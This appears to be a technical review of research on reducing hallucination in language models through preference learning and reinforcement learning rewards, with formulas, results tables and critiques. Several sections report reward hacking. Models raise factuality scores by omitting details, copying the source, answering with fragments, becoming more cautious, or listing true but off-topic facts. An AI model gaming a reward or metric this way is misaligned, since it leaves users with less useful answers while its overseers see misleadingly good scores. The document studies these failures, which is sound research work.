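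Mask-DPO did not measure instruction following. It tested mathematics, science and code, where the score on the MATH benchmark fell from 52.7 to 47.7, two coding scores fell by one to two points, and two other scores rose. The trained model's text was also more predictable to GPT-2, a small older model. The paper takes this as a sign of quality, but blander text would also be more predictable. These results show that the model kept most of its ability to solve problems, but not that it still obeys a word limit or writes answers that users prefer. There is some reason to doubt that it does, because Mask-DPO uses only factuality pairs, and FLAME had a lower win rate when it used only those.

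### Flipping pairs and adding a margin

A mask would not help if the preference data ranked the answers wrongly in the first place. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, give the example of a question about the capital of Australia. An annotator might prefer "The capital of Australia is Sydney, its largest and most iconic city" to the bare answer "Canberra". Their method, F-DPO, gives each answer a label *h*, which is 0 if the answer is factual and 1 if it is hallucinated. If the chosen answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, the two swap places. The loss is then:

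$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m-\lambda\,\Delta h)\big),\qquad \Delta h=h_l-h_w$$

Here *m* is the gap between the two log-ratios, as in ordinary DPO, and λ sets the size of the extra margin. After the swap, Δ*h* is 1 if only the rejected answer is hallucinated and 0 if both answers have the same label. Pairs with the same label therefore train the model exactly as in DPO.

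In the Australian pair, Sydney starts as the chosen answer with *h* = 1, and Canberra as the rejected one with *h* = 0. After the swap, Canberra is the chosen answer and Δ*h* = 1. If the log-ratio partway through training is +2 for Canberra and −3 for Sydney, then *m* = 5. With β = 0.1 and no extra margin, the loss is 0.47 and the pair's weight in the next update is 0.38. With λ = 100, the value Chaduvula and colleagues use in their main experiments, the scaled margin is 0.1 × (5 − 100) = −9.5, the loss is about 9.5 and the weight is above 0.999.

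Chaduvula and colleagues do not state their value of β, but if it was close to the common 0.1, the margin mainly keeps pairs that differ in truth from losing weight as the model learns to order them correctly. At the start of training, such a pair has a weight of 0.5 without the extra margin, 0.88 at λ = 20, 0.993 at λ = 50 and almost exactly 1 at λ = 100. With λ at 100, it keeps nearly its full weight until the log-ratio gap gets close to 100, which a real run may never reach. That would explain why they saw clear gains at 20, similar results between 50 and 100, and little benefit from going higher. It also means that the loss does little to stop the model from drifting on these pairs, so the learning rate and the length of training have to limit the drift.

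### Labels from a stronger model

The pairs come from Skywork, a public collection of about 80,000 preference pairs with judgements from people and models. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, labelled every answer as factual or hallucinated. Chaduvula and colleagues also used an unnamed language model to add two or three subtle errors to correct answers while keeping them confident in tone. Of the 45,000 pairs in the final set, 20,000 had a hallucinated answer only on the rejected side, 15,000 had two factual answers and 10,000 had two hallucinated ones.

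The rewritten answers can match the chosen answers in style more closely than most rejected answers do, which leaves the model few differences to learn from apart from the errors. But neither answer comes from the model being trained, and the InternLM result suggests that models learn less from such pairs.

Labels from another model avoid one weakness of self-judgement, because a model with better knowledge may catch errors that the trained model makes confidently. But GPT-4o-mini gets only the question and the answer, with no search results or Wikipedia passages, so its labels rely on its own knowledge. If it makes the same error as the trained model, it will label the true answer hallucinated and the false one factual. F-DPO will then swap a correctly ordered pair and train on the wrong order at full weight.

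The labelling prompt is also very strict. GPT-4o-mini must mark an answer as hallucinated if it is vague, incomplete or unverifiable, or if it leaves out critical facts, so some answers with that label contain no false statements. Penalising evasion may help keep answers informative, but it makes the label closer to a general mark for accuracy and completeness than to a test of truth.

Such labels take few resources to produce here because each answer needs a single yes-or-no judgement. F-DPO's data still depends on external models, so Chaduvula and colleagues' description of the method as free of them is true only of the training run.

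### Results on seven models

GPT-4o-mini also judged the answers, scoring each from 0 to 10, and a score below 5 counted as a hallucination. The table shows the hallucination rate on held-out Skywork prompts, then the hallucination rate and a helpfulness score on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, which were not in the training data.

| Model | Skywork: before | Skywork: DPO | Skywork: F-DPO | AlpacaEval: before | AlpacaEval: F-DPO | Helpfulness: before | Helpfulness: F-DPO |
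|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.432 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.110 | 0.090 | 7.30 | 7.60 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.098 | 0.142 | 0.116 | 0.044 | 0.045 | 8.10 | 8.14 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.182 | 0.238 | 0.082 | 0.020 | 0.014 | 8.54 | 8.55 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.258 | 0.290 | 0.154 | 0.020 | 0.021 | 8.40 | 8.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.424 | 0.302 | 0.084 | 0.017 | 0.030 | 8.21 | 8.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.072 | 0.092 | 0.068 | 0.023 | 0.011 | 8.10 | 8.12 |
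| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.072 | 0.080 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 8.50 | 8.50 |

On the Skywork prompts, ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate of five of the seven models, which supports the complaint about ordinary preference data. F-DPO produced a lower rate than DPO for all seven models, and a lower rate than the original model for all but Gemma-2-2B, which got slightly worse. Chaduvula and colleagues repeated the training of the 1B Llama model with three random seeds, and F-DPO's advantage over DPO was much larger than the variation between runs.

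The headline result is a fivefold drop in Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate on the Skywork prompts, from 0.424 to 0.084. On AlpacaEval, the rate rose from 0.017 to 0.030, or from about 14 answers to about 24. The original model's rates on the two sets are surprisingly far apart, and its helpfulness score was also much lower on Skywork (4.76) than on AlpacaEval (8.21). This suggests that something besides false claims, such as unfinished answers, made the model do worse on the Skywork prompts. If so, much of the fivefold drop may have little to do with hallucination.

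Both parts of the method seem to contribute. For Qwen2-7B, flipping alone lowered DPO's rate from 0.238 to 0.176, the margin alone to 0.150, and the two together to 0.082. The margin can help without flipping because, if the formula stays the same, the model in effect skips misordered pairs. Such a pair has Δ*h* = −1, so *m* − λΔ*h* becomes *m* + 100 and the loss is almost zero. For Gemma-2-9B, however, flipping alone did slightly better than the full method.

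Chaduvula and colleagues also removed the 10,000 pairs in which both answers were hallucinated. They conclude that keeping these pairs gives better results, citing Qwen2.5-14B, whose hallucination rate was 0.008 with them and 0.024 without. But removing them raised the average factuality score in four of the five models tested and lowered the hallucination rate in two of the five, so it is unclear whether the pairs help.

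Using GPT-4o-mini for both the labels and the scores risks reward hacking. Its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.8 in a sample of answers, which is good but does not show whether the two agreed equally well before and after training. The factuality scores can also depend on whether an answer is harmful. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a playful guide to arranging a divorce without alerting lawyers or the authorities. The DPO model writes one, and GPT-4o-mini gives it 1 out of 10 for factuality because it promotes illegal and unethical behaviour. In another example, the F-DPO model refuses to help bypass an agency's encryption and gets 9. The measured hallucination rate can therefore fall when a model becomes more cautious, even if its claims are no more accurate.

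TruthfulQA provides a check that does not depend on GPT-4o-mini. On 500 of its questions, Qwen2.5-14B gave the one correct option the highest probability 50.0% of the time before preference training, 58.5% after F-DPO and 47.2% after ordinary DPO. F-DPO also raised the score on a second measure, which allows several true options, from 0.357 to 0.531. These gains are too large to be due to chance, but they come from a single model and measure how it ranks given answers, not whether its own answers contain fewer errors. When it wrote answers itself, their similarity to the reference answers fell slightly.

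Chaduvula and colleagues tested instruction following only partially. They measured helpfulness on AlpacaEval, where scores barely changed except for Qwen3-8B, which lost 0.2 points, and the 1B model, which gained 0.3. The judge scored each answer for directness, clarity, completeness and usefulness, so a serious decline in the quality of general answers would probably have shown up. But most scores were already above 8, so small losses would be hard to see, and the scores are not head-to-head win rates. The evaluation also did not include a test of checkable constraints, such as IFEval. F-DPO may have kept its models helpful because, like the full FLAME method, it trains on ordinary preferences as well as factual ones.

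### Finer credit in online training

In standard GRPO, every token in an answer has the same advantage, so a false step in a solution that reaches the right result is reinforced as much as a true one. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, argue that this makes reasoning models hallucinate more. They report that DeepSeek-R1, trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, gave truthful answers to 45.2% of TruthfulQA questions, compared with 53.0% for DeepSeek-V3. Most of the 200 R1 errors they read from another test came from false steps in its reasoning.

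FSPO (factuality-aware step-wise policy optimisation) uses a small verifier, HHEM-2.1, to compare each sentence of the reasoning with Wikipedia passages. A supported sentence scores 1, a contradicted one −1 and any other 0. The reward is the average of these scores, plus 1 if the final answer is correct. The factuality score can also flip the sign of a sentence's advantage. For example, contradicted sentences get −1.2 in a solution with an advantage of +1.2, and supported sentences get +0.8 in a solution with an advantage of −0.8. A group of sampled answers can also provide a training signal when every final answer is wrong, as long as some score higher on factuality than others.

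Li and Ng trained on about 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 questions that each require several facts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 26.4% to 41.1%. Its accuracy on HaluEval, where it has to tell a correct answer from a hallucinated one, rose from 36.7% to 67.1%. Guessing between two answers should give about 50%, so the original 36.7% probably reflects some responses in an unusable format, and part of the gain may come from learning the format the test requires.

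A sentence can also mix true and false facts, and the verifier can be wrong. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *FARCA*, published in August, try to deal with both problems. GPT-4o splits each sentence into atomic claims and marks the words that express each one. HHEM then gives each claim a score *r* between −1 and 1. To estimate whether that score is reliable, the method removes the most relevant sentence from the evidence and checks the claim again. The more the score changes, the higher the reliability weight *w*. The advantage for the claim's tokens is:

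$$\bar{A}=(1-w)\,A+w\,r\,|A|$$

Suppose the whole solution has an advantage of +1 and a claim scores −0.8. If the score moves to −0.2 when the key evidence is removed, *w* is about 0.90 and the claim's tokens get an advantage of about −0.62. If the score does not move, *w* is about 0.31 and the tokens get about +0.44, so training still reinforces the claim.

This guards against a verifier that judges by wording alone, but it penalises pure invention only lightly. When the evidence doesn't cover an invented detail, removing a sentence changes little, so the detail gets a low weight. Song and colleagues found far more inconclusive claims than contradicted ones in long answers, so this could be a serious problem for questions that don't come with matching evidence.

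The table gives the average score on four hallucination tests for the two small models that Xie and colleagues trained.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| GRPO on mathematics only | 9.7 | 7.4 |
| GRPO on mathematics and factual questions | 23.2 | 18.0 |
| FSPO | 20.0 | 16.2 |
| FARCA | 25.4 | 20.6 |

Training on mathematics alone roughly halved the scores, which agrees with Li and Ng's warning. Most of the recovery came from adding factual questions and rewarding correct final answers, without checking any intermediate facts. FARCA added a little over two points to this, and FSPO did worse than ordinary GRPO. Li and Ng found the opposite for FSPO with a 7B model. The difference could be due to model size or to how well a competing group tuned FSPO. FARCA's models were still very inaccurate, scoring below 4 out of 100 on SimpleQA,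 a test of obscure facts.

In the ablations on the Qwen model, spreading the credit over whole sentences or giving every verdict equal weight each lowered the score by about one point. Neither the FSPO paper nor the FARCA paper tests instruction following. Both report better mathematics scores, which suggests that the factual reward did not weaken reasoning, but these scores don't measure whether the model follows requests for a particular length, format or tone.

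### How the training method affects other goals

All of these methods change the labels or how credit is assigned. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026), from a student workshop at EACL in March 2026, instead compares training methods. The study started from one SFT version of LLaMA-7B and trained it with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO. KTO learns from single answers marked as good or bad rather than from pairs. ORPO adds a preference term to the SFT loss and needs no reference model. The training data combined general instructions with safety examples and had no factuality labels, so any change in factuality was a side effect.

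On prompts like those in the training data, all the methods had similar factuality scores. On unfamiliar prompts, DPO and KTO scored highest and plain SFT lowest. PPO and DPO were the safest, while ORPO's safety dropped sharply on unfamiliar prompts. PPO also gave the best balance between concise answers and constructive refusals. A developer who chose KTO for its factuality might therefore end up with a less safe model than one trained with DPO.

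Llama-3.1-70B judged factuality by whether an answer was at least as accurate and complete as a reference answer, so an omission could lower the score as much as a falsehood. The judge agreed with human annotators on 77.6% of factuality comparisons but only 63.2% of conciseness comparisons, which makes the finding about PPO's balance less certain. Janiak and colleagues also suggest that the win rates in earlier studies partly reflect style and brevity.

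## Following instructions against staying faithful to a supplied text

When a user asks a model to summarise a contract, or to work from any other supplied text, hallucination means departing from that text. FLAME found a trade-off between instruction following and accuracy about the world. *Dancing in Chains* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested for a similar trade-off with supplied texts, in both directions.

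### Fine-tuning in both orders

Wu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning with two kinds of data. The grounded data, about 510,000 examples, came from two sets of questions with retrieved passages (Natural Questions and MS MARCO) and one set of news articles with summaries (CNN/Daily Mail). The instruction data, about 257,000 examples, came from public collections such as Dolly and ShareGPT. The researchers removed any instruction example that came with a text so that the two kinds of data did not overlap.

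Wu and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on the grounded data and then on the instruction data. For the opposite order, they took Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B already trained on ShareGPT conversations to follow instructions, and trained it on the grounded data.

Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the models' answers to open-ended instructions, then converted the ratings to a 0-to-1 scale. They measured faithfulness in two ways. When the answer should be a phrase from a passage, a program checked whether it appeared there word for word. For summaries and full-sentence answers, they used SummaC, a metric that estimates whether the source implies each sentence of the answer by comparing it with every sentence in the source and keeping the best match.

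Instruction tuning raised LLaMA's rating from 0.30 to 0.74 but lowered its faithfulness on summaries and full-sentence answers by a third, from 0.82 to 0.55. Faithfulness fell much less on phrase answers. In one example, the prompt contained an article on how to draw a spider's web. The grounded model's summary included two of the steps. After instruction tuning, the model described the article as "a simple and easy to follow tutorial" and left out all the steps.

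Answers in the instruction data averaged 305 tokens, compared with 6 to 76 in the grounded datasets, and longer answers leave more room for unsupported claims. But faithfulness also fell sharply among answers no longer than the reference answer, so length explains only part of the drop.

Every prompt that supplied a text told the model not to add information beyond it, so an unfaithful answer also disobeyed an instruction. The model had become better at open-ended requests but worse at following this instruction. The experiment may exaggerate the harm, because ordinary instruction data includes some examples with a supplied text.

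Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, found a related effect in released models. They asked eight open models to reproduce a sentence hidden in a long, irrelevant text, and most made more errors after instruction tuning. Errors fell when the researchers removed the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. Llama-2-13B-Chat reproduced 92.1% of the key words with the markers and 95.8% without them. The models could still find the sentence, but seem to have learned to attend less to text the user supplies. Wang and colleagues suspect that this comes from training examples that a model can answer from memory.

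Some of this resistance may be desirable. According to *Rewired or Gated?* (2026), instruction-tuned models follow a short false statement in the prompt less often than base models do. When a coherent passage supports the falsehood, the gap almost disappears, and both kinds follow it at least 88% of the time.

In the other direction, training on grounded data lowered Vicuna's instruction-following rating from 0.79 to 0.49. Shorter answers again explain part of the drop. On a sample of instructions, the rating fell by 36.8% overall, but by only 22.0% where the new answer was about as long as the old one. Asked for a sentence describing a baby duck, the original Vicuna wrote about a fluffy creature waddling after its mother, while the retrained model wrote that it is a young duck without its full adult plumage. The second sentence follows the instruction, but GPT-4's rating prompt also covered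 creativity, depth and detail. The study did not test checkable constraints.

### Why mixing the data helped only partly

The obvious remedy is to train on both kinds of data at once. The table shows the results of this for Vicuna, along with the results for ReSet, the method Wu and colleagues developed next.

| Further training of Vicuna-7B | Instruction following | Faithfulness: summaries and full sentences | Faithfulness: phrases |
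|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Grounded data only | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mixed data | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Mixed data, then ReSet (8,000 examples) | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Mixed data, then ReSet-S (2,000 examples) | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

(For ReSet, the paper prints 0.85 as the average for summaries and full sentences, but its three dataset scores average 0.88.)

Mixing recovered most of the lost instruction following with very little loss of faithfulness, but it didn't improve on training with grounded data alone. Wu and colleagues attribute this to conflicting objectives in the datasets, but judging by the individual scores, there may be an additional cause. On news summaries, the model scored 0.67 both with mixed data and with grounded data only, so the instruction data can't have been what limited its score. SFT trains the model to imitate the reference answers,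 and human-written reference summaries sometimes contain claims that the article doesn't support. Mixing changes how often the model sees each kind of reference answer but doesn't make any of them more faithful.

### ReSet: training on the best of the model's own answers

ReSet (rejection sampling for continued self-instruction tuning) uses self-generated data in place of the reference answers:

1. Start from the model trained on mixed data, and draw prompts from the instruction data and the three grounded datasets.
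2. Sample at least seven answers to each prompt under different settings. One setting is the temperature, which controls randomness. Another is how many of the likeliest tokens the model may choose from at each step.
3. Score every answer and keep the best one for each prompt, for a total of 2,000 from each of the four sources.
4. Fine-tune the mixed-data model on these 8,000 answers, once through and with a smaller learning rate.

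The score is

$$\text{score}=s_{\text{task}}+2\,s_{\text{goal}}$$

Here *s*_task measures agreement with the reference answer. For an instruction, *s*_goal is GPT-4's rating, and for a grounded prompt it is the faithfulness score. Suppose one summary has an overlap of 0.40 with the reference and a faithfulness of 0.60, while another has 0.30 and 0.80. Their scores are 1.6 and 1.9, so ReSet keeps the second summary even though it overlaps less with the reference.

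Each answer therefore gets a score for only one of the two goals. ReSet balances the goals through its mixture of prompts and does not select answers for doing well on both.

The fine-tuning set is usually less than 1% of the size of the mixed data, yet faithfulness rose from 0.67 to 0.77 on news summaries and from 0.80 to 0.95 on WikiSum, a summarisation dataset the model had not trained on. Instruction following stayed about the same.

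ReSet-S did even better on news summaries, reaching 0.88 with a quarter of the data. Wu and colleagues conclude that data quality matters more than quantity. But ReSet-S also sampled more answers per prompt and used ChatGPT instead of GPT-4 to judge instruction following during selection. Without a run on 2,000 ordinary ReSet examples, it is hard to tell which change helped.

A bigger concern is that the same faithfulness measures were used to select the training answers and score the final model. The unfamiliar datasets test whether the gains extend to new texts, but not whether they would appear under a different measure. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this risk and did no human evaluation. SummaC's best-match rule should give a copied sentence a nearly perfect score, so ReSet may have taught the model to copy more.

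### Ranking summaries with two imperfect metrics

Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (May 2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, used DPO instead of SFT. The model writes two summaries of a document, usually with very similar wording. One is the best result of beam search, which tracks several likely partial texts at once. The other is either the runner-up from the same search or the text produced by always choosing the most likely next token. Because the summaries differ so little in style, the model has to learn mostly from differences in content.

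Two metrics then compare each summary with the source. SBERTScore measures how similar their sentences are in meaning, and a version of SummaC estimates whether the source implies the summary's sentences. Both take little compute but are unreliable, and their scores are on different scales. Ye and colleagues therefore record only which summary scores higher on each metric, and discard the pair if the results differ. For example, they would discard a pair that scored 0.81 and 0.78 on SBERTScore but 0.40 and 0.65 on SummaC. In samples of 1,000 pairs, the two metrics ranked the summaries differently in 27% to 37% of cases.

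Discarding these pairs improved consistency in 11 of 16 comparisons and reduced it in the other five. The filter can remove a pair when one metric is wrong, but not when both are wrong in the same way.

The table shows consistency before and after training, measured by AlignScore, which was not used in training. The win rate is how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's summary to the starting model's, over 500 documents.

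| Model | News: before | News: after | News: win rate | Reddit: before | Reddit: after | Reddit: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-large | 61.9 | 86.6 | 51.4% | 84.9 | 94.2 | 47.2% |
| GPT-J-6B | 59.7 | 75.8 | 44.2% | 89.6 | 93.8 | 46.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 86.1 | 88.7 | 42.0% | 91.4 | 93.5 | 43.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 82.5 | 83.2 | 39.0% | 89.1 | 90.9 | 40.8% |

Consistency rose in all eight cases, but the win rate was below 50% in seven, and in five of those the shortfall is too large to be due to chance. The reason GPT-4o-mini gave most often for its choices was that the other summary had more detail. Ye and colleagues think their models leave out details to reduce the risk of error. Overlap with the human reference summaries also fell every time, by 0.5 to 4.5 points, although some of those references contain hallucinations.

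They consider the trade-off acceptable. It clearly is for BART, an older and much smaller model, whose consistency on news rose by 25 points with no measurable loss of preference. But the DeepSeek model gained less than a point on news and lost 61% of its comparisons. *TrueBrief* (2026) also reports that DPO improves faithfulness most in models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, with diminishing returns above that size.

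Training on general human preferences had the opposite effect. On Reddit posts, GPT-4o-mini preferred the RLHF models' summaries to those of Ye and colleagues about 60% of the time, but RLHF lowered AlignScore for all three models tested. FLAME's instruction-only DPO showed the same pattern on biographies.

Scoring summaries on completeness as well as faithfulness might prevent some of the loss of detail. *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* (2024) scores them on faithfulness, completeness and conciseness. In one of its DPO pairs, the chosen summary is more faithful and more concise than the rejected one, but both cover 60% of the key facts, so the pair doesn't train the model to improve faithfulness by leaving out key facts.

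### Cheaper checks and the copying shortcut

To check an answer to an open-ended question, a checker must first find evidence, and Song and colleagues found that search results often aren't enough to judge a claim. When the prompt supplies a text, the checker needs no other evidence, because any claim the text doesn't support is unfaithful by definition. This is why Ye and colleagues needed only source documents and two small metrics to build their preference pairs.

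A model can get a high faithfulness score by copying the source. According to *FEQA* (2020), summarisers that copy whole sentences are largely faithful for that reason, and errors become more common as the wording moves away from the source.

Training for faithfulness can badly damage instruction following. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with GRPO on 10,000 short questions about supplied passages, rewarding answers that matched the known answer. The model learned to answer nearly everything with a fragment. Asked to summarise an article about stand-up comedy, it wrote only "Comedy clubs". GPT-4o's rating for the quality of its long answers fell from 64.3 to 23.5, and the faithfulness metric became meaningless.

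To fix this, Si and colleagues had the model write a full-sentence answer followed by a short one. The short answer earns a point if it is correct. The long answer then replaces the passage in a new prompt, and earns a point if the model can still answer the question from it. The model gets a third point for using the right format. With this reward, the quality rating rose to 79.7, and the average faithfulness score on three long-answer tasks was 74.6, up from 66.6 for the untrained model. The reward discourages copying less than it does fragments, because a long answer copied word for word from the passage would still earn its point.

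A fairer test of faithfulness takes copying into account. *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021) trains several versions of a summariser to copy to different degrees and plots their faithfulness against the amount copied. A new system's "effective faithfulness" is how far it scores above or below this curve at its own level of copying. If it scores 0.90 where the curve gives 0.88, nearly all of its apparent advantage comes from copying. Some methods improve faithfulness with little extra copying. In *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* (2023), one decoding method raised faithfulness by 30% in relative terms, while abstractiveness, the degree of rewording, fell by only 7%. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Ye and colleagues report such a comparison of faithfulness and copying for their trained models.

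Copying may be what the user wants, for example when a doctor needs to trace an answer to its source. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, deliberately train for it with DPO. They measure it by coverage κ and density δ:

$$\kappa=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{f\in F}|f|,\qquad \delta=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{f\in F}|f|^2$$

|*A*| is the length of the answer in tokens, and *F* is the set of copied fragments. A 20-token answer with copied runs of eight and four tokens has a coverage of 0.6 and a density of 4. If the same 12 tokens were scattered singly, coverage would still be 0.6 but density would fall to 0.6. To keep the training answers readable and relevant, Long and colleagues also filter them for fluency and for similarity to the question.

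*Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) builds its preference pairs from false passages, such as one that says the English footballer Bobby Moore was American. The chosen answer follows the passage and the rejected one follows the facts. On FaithEval, a test whose passages contradict common knowledge, Context-DPO trained on 18,000 samples gave the passage's answer on 80.2% of questions. A later method reached 92.8% with Llama-3-8B and only 365 training samples. Bi, Huang and colleagues report no harm on TruthfulQA, but their "instruction following" test only measures whether a model accepts false facts stated in the prompt.

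## Meta's factual reasoning model: online reinforcement learning with a three-part reward

When a prompt has no source text, a factuality reward has to score the open-ended answer against whatever a search finds. Chen and colleagues at Meta built such a reward for online reinforcement learning, in a paper released in August 2025 and revised in July 2026. They used it to train a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers.

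### The hallucination gap of reasoning models

Chen and colleagues first compared two reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts. They used VeriScore to check the models' answers to six sets of questions that call for long, factual responses. They also used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to judge which model in each pair answered better.

| Model | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against counterpart |
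|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.4% | 21.9 | – |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 38.3% | 27.3 | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 44.7% | 27.0 | 55.0% |

QwQ's precision was 13 points lower than Qwen2.5's, and R1's was 10 points lower than V3's, yet GPT-4o preferred the answers from QwQ and R1. QwQ gave more correct detail than Qwen2.5. On LongFact, one of the six sets, its averages imply about nine more supported claims per answer, but also roughly 20 more unsupported ones. R1 gave slightly less correct detail than V3.

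Chen and colleagues suspect that the cause is reinforcement learning aimed at mathematics and code, which does not reward a model for getting facts right. The FARCA experiments support this, since GRPO on mathematics alone roughly halved two small models' scores on hallucination tests. But the models in each pair may differ in other parts of their training.

R1 dates from January 2025 and QwQ-32B from March 2025, so both are several generations old. Some newer studies make a cleaner comparison by switching reasoning on and off in the same model. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does this with five Qwen3 models on TriviaQA, a set of short-answer trivia questions. In the 8B model, reasoning corrected a wrong answer on 11.7% of the questions and turned a right answer into a wrong one on 7.5%,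 a net gain of about four points. The other four sizes also gained overall. When reasoning made an answer wrong, the model had often written a phrase such as "Wait, no, maybe that's not right" in its chain of thought and then abandoned the correct answer.

In newer models, extended thinking has reduced some kinds of error and increased others. *HalluWorld* (2026) tests models on questions about a situation described in the prompt. With extended thinking, Claude Opus 4.6 made fewer errors on questions that need only careful reading (1.7%, down from 3.7%), but more on questions about what would happen next (25.2%, up from 20.1%). Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern.

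Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, asked models about terms that do not exist, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and counted any answer that did not abstain as a hallucination. They report that reasoning models did worse, but they compared different model families, and Gemma 3 12B, which they do not class as a reasoning model, had the worst scores in most categories. More reasoning did not make OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B hallucinate more. It explained the meaning of 55% of the invented terms at low reasoning effort and 41% at medium, counting only finished responses.

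None of these three studies scores long factual answers, so they don't show whether the gap that Chen and colleagues measured persists in current models. They do suggest that reasoning can improve factual accuracy as well as harm it, so training a model to reason more carefully may help.

### True statements that do not answer the question

Chen and colleagues first had to make VeriScore fast enough for online training. They then found that the model could raise its factuality score without giving better answers.

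A model can raise its factual precision by saying less, as in many earlier experiments, or by saying true things about something else. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", a model from an early run replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was precise and detailed but told the user almost nothing about Wildes.

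VeriScore cannot detect this because it checks whether each claim is supported, not whether it is relevant. Its completeness term doesn't help either, since a fact about immigration law counts towards *K* as much as a fact about Wildes. Chen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model could recite the same accurate Wikipedia article in response to every question and score very well.

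### The reward, with numbers

The reward therefore has a term for precision, one for detail and one for relevance:

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbb{1}(y\succ y_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

*F* is the number of supported claims and *T* the total number of claims. The last term is a bonus of μ if a judge prefers the answer *y* to the base model's answer *y*_ref, and 0 otherwise. Here "base model" means Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the finished assistant that training started from. An answer in the wrong format gets −1, whatever its content.

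The judge is also Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It first writes its own answer to the question, then decides whether that answer or the new one follows the user's instructions better and is of higher quality. It is prompted to ignore length and not to check facts, which VeriScore does separately.

Suppose λ is 0.01 and μ is 0.1. An answer to the question with 30 of its 40 claims supported, which wins the comparison, scores

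$$\frac{30}{41}+0.01\log 31+0.1\approx 0.73+0.03+0.10\approx 0.87.$$

An off-topic answer with 50 of its 52 claims supported, which loses the comparison, scores

$$\frac{50}{53}+0.01\log 51\approx 0.94+0.04=0.98.$$

The off-topic answer still gets the higher reward because the bonus offsets a difference of only ten percentage points in precision, or about four claims in an answer with 40. The value of μ would have to be above about 0.22 to reverse the order in this example.

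In practice the bonus can do more than this suggests, because GRPO compares answers by the same model to the same question, and their precision is often similar. Chen and colleagues sample four answers per question. Suppose these have precision scores of 0.75, 0.73, 0.72 and 0.80. On precision alone, the mean is 0.75, so training reinforces the fourth answer and has no effect on the first. If only the first answer wins the comparison, the bonus raises its reward to 0.85 and the mean to 0.775. Training then reinforces the first answer more strongly than the fourth, because its advantage is +0.075 and the fourth's is +0.025. A model that has not yet learned to drift off topic might therefore never start, even though a fully off-topic answer would earn a higher reward if one appeared.

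The detail term has little effect at λ = 0.01, where doubling the number of supported claims from 30 to 60 adds less than 0.01 to the reward. The "+1" in the first term, which Chen and colleagues include to avoid dividing by zero, does more to discourage very short answers. Because of it, an answer whose claims are all supported scores 0.5 on that term with one claim, 0.91 with ten and 0.98 with 50, instead of 1 each time, so an answer that gives only one safe fact scores poorly even if λ is zero.

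### Training Llama-3.1-8B

Chen and colleagues wanted training questions that people might really ask and that need factual knowledge. They tried using a language model to pick such questions from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots, but the selection was noisy, so they had a Llama 4 model write 7,000 new questions, using prompts from WildChat and LongFact as examples. One was "Why do some materials conduct electricity better than others?"

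The first stage was SFT on 3,000 of these questions. The base model answered each one ten times, guided by two hand-written examples of careful reasoning, and the most precise answer became the training target. The model therefore learns from the start to leave out details it is unsure of, as in the example about the Haymarket Riot of 1886. The reasoning there does not establish whether two or six people died at an earlier rally, and concludes that the answer should mention only "multiple casualties".

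From there, Chen and colleagues trained one model with DPO and others with GRPO, using the remaining 4,000 questions. For DPO they sampled ten answers per question and paired the two that differed most in precision, requiring a difference of more than ten points and lengths within about 10% of each other. They added the length rule to keep DPO from learning to write short answers. This left 3,700 pairs.

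The table gives averages over the six test sets. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with the base model's. The weights λ and μ are in brackets.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | – | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | – | 37.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO: precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
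| SFT, then GRPO: precision and detail (0.01, 0) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| SFT, then GRPO: precision and relevance (0, 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
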